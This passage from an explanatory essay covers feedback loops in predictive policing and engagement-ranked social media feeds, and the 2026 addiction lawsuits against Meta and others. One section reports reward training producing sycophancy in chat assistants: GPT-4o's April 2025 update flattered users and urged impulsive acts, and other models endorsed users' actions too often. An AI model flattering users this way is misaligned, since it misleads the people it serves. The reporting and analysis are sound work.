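| 2 | 52% | 576 | 476 |
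| 13 | 76% | 834 | 242 |
| 25 | 91% | 999 | 92 |
| 49 | 99% | 1,089 | 10 |

After four years, the record has more than 100 crimes in North for every one in South, although the real difference is 10%. Nobody in the example made a mistake or acted in bad faith, and a commander who checked the forecasts against the record would think they were excellent. Small differences matter even more in PredPol's method, which flags the squares with the highest forecasts instead of dividing patrols in proportion, so a tiny lead can decide where all the extra patrols go.

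### Crimes that residents report

Police learn of most burglaries from victims, regardless of where officers are patrolling. Suppose residents of both districts report the same proportion of crimes, so that North has 10% more reports than South. If the department counts these reports along with the crimes its patrols discover, North's share of patrols no longer climbs to 100%.

| Monthly reports (North / South) | Share of recorded crime that residents reported | Where North's share of patrols settles |
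|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 110 / 100 | 16% | 63% |
| 550 / 500 | 50% | 55% |
| 2,200 / 2,000 | 80% | 53% |

Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give North 52.4%. Reports weaken the feedback loop a lot even when they make up only half the record, though they don't quite remove it. The danger should therefore be much greater for drug possession, which police mostly find by looking, than for burglary.

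But reports are also biased. If people in North were twice as likely to call the police, a department that used only reports would send 69% of its patrols there, a share that would be stable but wrong. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), official US surveys found that victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and an earlier survey found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* suggests that switching from arrest data to victims' reports doesn't make the tools less biased.

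### A correction and what it needs

The researchers who built the urn model also proposed a fix. When a patrol discovers a crime, the department adds it to the forecasting data with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, so discoveries from the more heavily patrolled district are less likely to be added.

In month 13 of the example, North has 76% of the patrols and finds 834 crimes, while South has 24% and finds 242. The department keeps 24% of North's discoveries, about 202, and 76% of South's, about 183. This restores the true ratio of 1.1 to 1, and next month's patrols go back to a 52/48 split. This correction works for any division of patrols and doesn't require access to the forecasting software, since it changes only the data the software receives.

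The correction requires a log of where officers went. The Markup asked 38 police departments for one, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day's worth. A district with no patrols produces no discoveries to reweight, so the department has to keep visiting places where it expects to find little crime. The correction also assumes that a patrol finds the same fraction of crime everywhere. If officers search people's pockets in North and just drive through South, the corrected figures will still make North look worse. Nor does the correction adjust for differences in residents' reporting. In the example, it discards almost two-thirds of the discoveries, which a department that paid for a data-driven system would be reluctant to accept.

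### Simulated patrols in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could estimate drug use from a national health survey instead of police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics to estimate the number of drug users in each grid square.

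Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests in 2010 as places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

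That first result shows the algorithm reproducing a bias in its data. To study the feedback loop, they increased the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares kept widening relative to the gap in a run without the extra crimes.

The 20% is assumed, not measured from Oakland's patrols. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. More importantly, the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. Even records that were representative at first would become skewed once patrols followed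 the forecasts and found more crime there. This reply is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is for the crimes that PredPol forecasts.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems in simulations using crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew over time in most scenarios, but a change in the pattern of reported crime could shift police attention to different neighbourhoods and interrupt the growth. The systems also responded differently to feedback, so the urn model, which moves steadily in one direction, is probably too simple for a real city.

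### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence comes from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, first reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). Each day, officers in a division received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet. Days were randomly assigned to use boxes chosen by either the software or a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

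At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and the figures were too imprecise to show that the software did better.

Brantingham and colleagues used the same experiment to study who was arrested. Across whole divisions, the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between software days and control days, and total arrests were about the same. Inside the target boxes, arrests roughly doubled on software days, from 169 to 326 across the three divisions, adjusted for unequal numbers of days. The researchers attribute this increase to the software picking boxes with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9% to 8.5%.

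This is useful evidence against the claim that forecasts lead officers to arrest a higher proportion of minorities than an analyst's map would. It is weaker evidence about the total burden of arrests. In the boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, and an unchanged ethnic mix does little to help the additional people arrested there. Adjusting for crime can also hide the feedback loop. If recorded crimes include offences that patrols discovered, heavier patrolling raises both arrests and recorded crimes, so the ratio between them can stay flat even as the loop continues.

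The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020) notes that Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the think tank R Street Institute, points out that several of the 2015 study's authors had a financial stake in the company. It contrasts their result with a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where RAND, an American research organisation, found that a forecasting model led to no meaningful drop in property crime.

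### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The simulations predict growing bias, while the Los Angeles trial found no change in the ethnic mix of arrests. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Lum and Isaac compared forecasts with an estimate of drug use, whereas the trial compared software with human analysts who also drew on police information. If the software's maps and the analysts' maps carried the same bias, the trial would show no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their analysis whether the arrests were already biased.

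The crimes also differ between the two cities. Victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police learn about, so the feedback loop should be weak in Los Angeles and strong for Oakland's drug records. Brantingham and colleagues seem to accept this, writing that "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that forecast discretionary crimes or arrests.

The trial's design also makes a feedback loop hard to detect. Software days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so the analysts could presumably use whatever officers had recorded on earlier software days. A growing bias in the records would have affected both sides of the comparison. A direct test would assign whole districts to one method for several years and measure crime with something other than police records, such as a survey of victims. None of these studies did that, so the loop is still poorly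 measured in police work, although it is well established mathematically.

### Forecasts that officers ignored or repurposed

The loop also depends on officers following the forecasts, which they apparently didn't do in Plainfield. The Markup examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica made for the town between 25 February and 18 December 2018. It left out 129 for places that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime. A prediction counted as correct if residents or police reported the predicted type of crime in that place during a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

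The success rate was low partly because the software made so many predictions. It issued about 80 a day, but Plainfield never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in a day, so even a perfect forecaster would have been wrong on most of them. The Markup did not compare the software with an analyst or a random choice of squares, which would have been a fairer test. Still, patrol officers have very little reason to follow predictions that are wrong more than 99% of the time. A police captain said the department hardly used the software, if at all, and none of the five arrests in predicted places during the period came from officers acting on a prediction.

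Chicago's police used their predictions, though not as planned. In March 2013 the department distributed a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. The first model scored people's chance of becoming a homicide *victim* by counting how often police had arrested them with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. Robert McDaniel, who was on the list, was 22 and had no violent record when a police commander came to his home to warn him against committing further crimes.

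*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for RAND. The department would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers compared those on it with people of similar age, criminal history and risk score who weren't. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on small numbers, nine people on the list and five in the matched group, and because dates were missing, the researchers couldn't tell whether the list had caused more shootings. They thought it more likely that detectives looked for suspects on the list after a shooting, which is what the police told them.

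Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year were on the list, and 423 of its 426 members were not killed. Being one of the 423 does little harm to someone who is offered a job or counselling, but a great deal to someone whom detectives suspect after every local shooting. The right threshold for listing people therefore depends on how the list is used, as it did with fraud flags.

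A person-based score can also create a feedback loop. Arresting two people together creates a new link in the data, which can raise one person's score if the other is later killed. Saunders and colleagues found no significant rise in overall arrests of listed people, so the loop remains only a possibility in Chicago. The list did grow, and Upturn's *Predictive Policing Isn't About the Future* puts it at almost 400,000 people, nearly 290,000 of whom had scores that police said would bring more scrutiny.

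### What police forces and vendors gain

Lum and Isaac based their assumption of 20% more crime on officers' incentives. If a department judges officers by arrests or stops, an officer who spends a quiet shift in a marked square has a reason to look for minor offences there. Each one the officer finds improves their figures and makes the forecast look more accurate.

In Chicago, senior officers were supposed to hold district commanders to account for their use of the list at regular performance meetings. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at these meetings, and the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of them. Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the people listed, so most told officers to make contact with them, which is easy to do and to count. Listed people became about 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form on which officers record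 an encounter. Saunders and colleagues caution that this may partly be because officers filled in more cards knowing that commanders cared about them, in which case the performance measure was producing some of the data. In a news report kept by the AI Incident Database, Chicago's police responded that the evaluation covered a very early version of the list and that they had since integrated the list with their "management accountability process". Integration would give commanders a stronger reason to act on the list, but it would not make contacting people more effective at preventing shootings.

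Vendors have little reason to expose the feedback loop. Plainfield's contract set a fee of $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Geolitica argued that a patrol in a predicted square deters crime, so a customer could count a crime there as a correct forecast and a quiet night as a successful patrol. Telling the two apart required patrol logs, which hardly any department produced. Geolitica's website quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted squares, but the town's police captain could not explain his account.

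Incentives can distort crime records in either direction. A police department gains by discovering more crime if the city allocates officers according to recorded crime, and by recording less if the mayor judges the police chief by falling crime. Either way, the records become a worse proxy for actual crime, and a forecasting system trained on them learns the distortion.

These accounts leave out the harms to residents of the marked squares. The Markup cites research in which Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped suffered more distress and later committed more delinquent acts. Another study linked heavier use of force in New York neighbourhoods to fewer calls to the city's non-emergency line. If people there also stop reporting crimes, patrol discoveries will make up a larger share of the record, and the feedback loop is strongest when that share is large.

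### Systems dropped, renamed and planned

Some of the best-known American customers stopped using place forecasts years ago. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* records that Los Angeles dropped PredPol in spring 2020 and that Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing that June. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-management product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had acquired another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. A ban or a cancelled contract with one vendor therefore doesn't show whether software still directs patrols.

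Predictive policing has also moved towards richer data about individuals. In September 2026, Techdirt quoted a 404 Media investigation that found US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass intelligence to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. In its own commentary, Techdirt suspects that one attraction is civil forfeiture, which lets authorities seize property they link to crime. If agencies keep what they seize, the stops would bring in money as well as data.

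*Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the campaign group Liberty, says that police in the United Kingdom use algorithms to predict where crime will happen, who will commit it and who the victims might be. The EU, by contrast, has banned some predictions about individuals. The newest British plans mostly concern investigations. In June, IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported on a national AI hub meant to speed up cases and automate paperwork, which could free 3,000 officers for frontline duties. In July, Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) described much wider data sharing between forces, and tools being developed with the American company Palantir to analyse mobile phone data. Neither plan is a crime forecast, but if forces later build forecasts on the shared records, one force's patrol habits could influence where another sends its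 officers.

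## Content ranking and the pursuit of engagement

Social media platforms, like police forces that use crime forecasts, learn from records that their own decisions help to create. People can react only to the posts a platform shows them, and the platform uses those reactions to choose what to show next. The commercial stakes are much larger for platforms. A platform funded by advertising earns more when people use it more, whether or not they are later glad they did.

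### How a feed ranks posts

Most people who open Facebook could see far more posts than they have time to read, so software has to choose. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, breaks the process into four parts, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, gives a similar account:

1. The software collects the inventory, meaning all the posts from friends, pages and groups that the person could see.
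2. It looks up signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how old it is.
3. It predicts how likely the person is to react in various ways, for instance by commenting or sharing.
4. It combines the predictions into a relevancy score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

In its simplest form, the score is

score = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

Each p is the probability that this person will react to this post in a particular way, and each w is the weight, or number of points, that the company gives that reaction. The real system is far more complex and has many layers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021, *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*). Other platforms also rank by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, comments, shares and time spent. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether somebody would linger on a tweet for at least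 two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

Suppose a feed ranks two posts, a friend's holiday photo and an argument about a local politician. A like is worth 1 point.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
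| Holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Political argument | 5% | 4% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The photo ranks first when a comment is worth 5 points, but when a comment is worth 30, the argument ranks first with a score twice as high. The order flips at a little over 8 points. The predictions are the same in both columns, and the person is still six times as likely to like the photo. Those predictions could be perfectly accurate, so a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal the change.

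Comments are a proxy here for something like interest or human contact. "Congratulations!" and "You're an idiot" may both earn the full 30 points.

### Where the business incentive enters

Engineers can check a prediction against what the person then did, but no fact about a user determines how many likes a comment is worth. Somebody at the company has to choose that weight, and the choice depends on what the company wants more of.

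The incentive to raise engagement also affects which ranking changes a platform ships. The platform usually runs an A/B test, in which it tries a new version of its ranking on a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and keeps the version if the chosen measures improve. Suppose a team proposes 100 changes, half of which would make users better off and half worse off. If 40% of the good changes and 60% of the bad ones raise engagement, and the company ships whatever raises engagement, it will ship 20 good changes and 30 bad ones, even if nobody on the team wants a worse feed.

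Facebook had strong reasons to care about engagement. Advertising brought in nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and the company warned investors in financial filings that revenue could suffer if people engaged less. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, sets that warning beside chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's denial to Congress that Facebook aimed to increase the time people spend on their feeds. The Facebook Papers are internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress in 2021.

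One of them, a staff presentation from May 2018, was titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably". People preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones, and usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. But the author argued that a good ranking algorithm removes the drawback of weak friendships, since it hides the dull posts of people you barely know, and that this discourages everyone from posting anything personal. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

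Critics sometimes understate the case for ranking by engagement. A chronological feed can bury news from a user's sister under posts from a page that publishes 20 times a day, and people tend to click on things they like. Ranking by engagement becomes a problem when a company keeps using it where engagement no longer reflects what people value.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would put more emphasis on interaction between friends and family, which the company called "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to each other. He also told users he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

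*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes how Facebook then scored interactions with a points system. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

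The company had some basis for these values. A CNN Business report carried by KEYT describes surveys that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. This finding supports the multipliers more than it supports a large gap between a like and a comment.

Facebook also had a business motive, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee gave both reasons, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The company seems to have believed that the same change would serve both motives.

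The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

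Publishers had noticed the new weights too. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that autumn to complain that divisive posts did well while self-care articles and animal stories had trouble reaching readers. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

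Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to ones that did better on the platform.

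This evidence varies in quality. BuzzFeed had a reason to blame the algorithm, having lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party that runs nasty posts has an obvious one. One security firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but its count began before the change, during the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) describes measurements by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles on divisive topics had risen but couldn't show what would have happened without the change. The most persuasive evidence comes from Facebook's own data scientists, who had the data and little to gain by embarrassing their employer. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

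Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. This is true, but the data scientists had claimed only that the change rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering that claim, saying that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

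### What happened to the proposed fixes

The integrity team did find problems, and its proposals then had to pass the same kind of test as any other change.

One target was "downstream MSI", an estimate of how much a person's friends, and friends of friends, would comment on and share a post if it travelled along a chain of reshares. The algorithm added this to its prediction of how the person would react. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will reshare the political argument in the table, and that a reshare would earn 100 points further down the chain. That adds one point to the post's score, nearly as much as all the person's own likely reactions. A post can therefore rank higher in someone's feed because it is likely to provoke strangers, even if it barely interests that person.

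Early tests suggested that reducing this component for civic and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote in a memo afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

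That sentence shows the incentive more clearly than anything else in the documents. MSI started as a proxy for well-being, but within about two years a well-being proposal was not allowed to damage it. The practical test for an accident is what operators do once they have seen the results, and under that test the feed was by then running largely as specified. However, Facebook was already making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, and in August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the chance of someone commenting on or sharing political content. Backstrom said the company had decided that, for topics like politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

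Facebook at first counted an angry emoji, like its other reaction emojis, as five likes, and an employee asked early on whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, Nieman Lab (2021) reports. By September 2020 a reaction earned between 0 and 2 points, according to a summary of the leaked documents, *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

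When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the platform did not change. The company had no profit to lose by making this change, which complicates the claim that it knowingly traded public harm for profit. It took years to find this out, partly because its rules required people who wanted a safer feed to prove that engagement would not fall.

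Removing one weight also does not stop the ranking from favouring posts that make people angry. If the argument in the table also has a 10% chance of an angry reaction worth 5 points, its score is 1.75. Without those points it falls to 1.25, which is still twice the photo's score, because angry readers also comment. Cutting a post's final score was also unreliable. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged to be bad, but Nieman Lab notes that a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

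### Do people want what the algorithm picks?

Experiments can test some of the beliefs that staff recorded in internal documents, starting with whether an engagement-based feed gives people what they would choose for themselves.

Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, outside the feed, and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

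This comparison of the two sets controls for whom people follow, which earlier studies often failed to do. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed usually vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the algorithm's feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological one.

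| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people very slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose to a plain list of recent tweets, but they liked its political choices less than the plain list. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. So the platform was choosing political tweets based on people's behavior, even though that conflicted with what they said they wanted.

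What people say they want is also a proxy, and a feed built on it could become a more comfortable echo chamber. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one reduced hostile content without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

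The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people answering questions about 20 tweets are in a more thoughtful mood than people casually scrolling. The study also covers the algorithm as it was in early 2023, a few months before Twitter became X.

### Do feeds change people's attitudes?

A feed that makes someone briefly angrier may not change their politics. The largest test of lasting effects was a set of experiments that academics ran in cooperation with Meta around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. A companion experiment removed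 reshared posts from people's feeds. The paper's title states that reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

These findings are evidence against the claim that ranking turns ordinary users into partisans within weeks, because the samples were large enough to detect fairly small effects.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) did find a change. The researchers wrote a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as pages loaded, so they did not need the company's cooperation. Software classified posts in real time by whether they expressed any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or partisan hostility. For a week, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and up for others. Among 1,256 participants, seeing fewer of these posts warmed feelings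 towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about as much.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the 2020 experiment it reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and those effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much hostile content people saw. They showed that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's algorithm has made Americans more hostile. Milli and colleagues provide some of the evidence needed for that broader claim, since they found that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile posts. But the two studies looked at different versions of the platform, and nobody knows whether a 2-point shift after a week would grow, fade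 or stay the same over several years.

### What an experiment on individuals can miss

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people on a platform that otherwise stayed the same. Suppose a political party publishes ten posts a week. When everyone had a chronological feed, five of the ten attacked opponents. Under engagement ranking, the party has learned to publish eight attacks a week.

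Researchers now give one user in a thousand a chronological feed. These users see the party's posts as published, so eight in ten are attacks. Everyone else has a ranked feed that favours attacks, and nine in ten of the party's posts they see are attacks. The experiment finds a difference of one post in ten. But if the platform gave everybody a chronological feed, the party would have no reason to keep attacking and might go back to five attacks in every ten posts. The difference from the ranked feed would then be four posts in ten, most of which the experiment could never detect.

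Milli and colleagues call these "general equilibrium" effects and note that both their study and the 2020 study of feed algorithms leave them out. The same difficulty arose in the Los Angeles policing trial, where the analysts could use records from days when the software had directed patrols. Ranking also influences whom people choose to follow, so even a chronological feed partly reflects past rankings.

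Some harms would not appear in a survey of users. If a political party changes its tax policy because angry posts about tax spread well, the change also affects voters who have never used Facebook. This is an externality, and comparing users who had different feeds can't measure it.

This argument should be used with restraint, because it could explain away any null result. The accounts from Poland and Spain suggest that the effect on publishers is real, but they do not measure its size. A platform could estimate the size better by changing the ranking for whole countries at different times and tracking what publishers and parties post, although countries differ in many other ways. The European Union already requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, so regulators could request such a test as part of that process.

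### The same mechanism in a chat assistant

Developers train chat assistants with a weighted sum similar to the one that ranks a feed. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Developers have to decide how much each signal counts.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. The candid reply ranks higher on quality alone, but the flattering one ranks higher if a thumbs-up counts for more than half as much as quality. A feed can only promote flattery or outrage that somebody has already written, whereas training changes what the assistant writes.

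OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

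The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this change and several others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

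Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it launched the model because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over such problems even when the A/B results are good.

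This was an accident by the definition used here, since the company didn't want the behaviour and quickly withdrew it. OpenAI also didn't mention commercial pressure in its account. But its A/B tests measured usage patterns, among other things, and milder flattery that pleased users without alarming anyone could have passed those tests and stayed.

Later measurements suggest that milder sycophancy is common. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts meant to provoke them. But that autumn, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al.) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again. A developer that chooses models by whether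 users come back would therefore be selecting for sycophancy.

### The 2026 court cases

In thousands of American lawsuits, individuals, school districts and local governments accuse social media companies of designing platforms to encourage compulsive use by children. They say this contributed to anxiety, depression and suicide. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

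The plaintiffs have to work around Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so they have concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically block claims about how a company designs its own product (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes*, 2026).

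The first individual case to reach a jury involved a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused requests for a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July, repeating that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube, which had argued at trial that it isn't a social media platform, appealed a few days later.

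Negligence fits the harms in this section fairly well, because a company can be negligent without wanting to hurt anyone and without its software malfunctioning. The verdict is limited evidence about ranking, though, because it concerns one person, and research on young people in general is mixed. Scientific American mentions studies that liken social media's addictive effect to that of gambling, but also evidence that moderate users report higher well-being than non-users. Design is also hard to separate from content, since an endless feed would not keep users awake if the posts were boring. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) questions the legal route even though it accuses Meta of putting growth ahead of safety, and it warns readers to consider what they are cheering for.

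A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety. The penalty was $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

The states have obtained the largest changes to the product. In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in California, Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states and several territories. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 1.4% of Facebook's 2020 revenue. The design terms may matter more. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 am, and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states.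 Only a parent can lift the time limits. The deal still needed court approval when the states announced it.

Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed without personalised ranking, and will get prompts to turn off autoplay. The published terms don't specify how Meta should weigh a comment against a like for teenagers who keep the ranked feed, and adults' feeds won't change. If other large platforms accept similar rules, Meta will pay up to $5 billion more and the daily limit will drop to one hour. This condition reflects how easily teenagers who face limits on one app can move to another.

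The second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers, who said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3. Both had already settled with YouTube and TikTok. Meta settled with one of them days before the trial and with the other on 30 October, two days after jury selection began (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap settled with both on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). The settlements left the jury with nothing to decide, so the March verdict was still the only one from the Los Angeles test cases, and both companies in that case were appealing.

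## Competition and harms that no single actor can prevent

Parts of Meta's settlement depend on what other platforms do. The Australian and Dutch agencies had no rivals, and either government could have ended most of the harm on its own. When several organisations compete, each may want a harm to stop and still have a reason to keep contributing to it.

### Two firms and a payoff table

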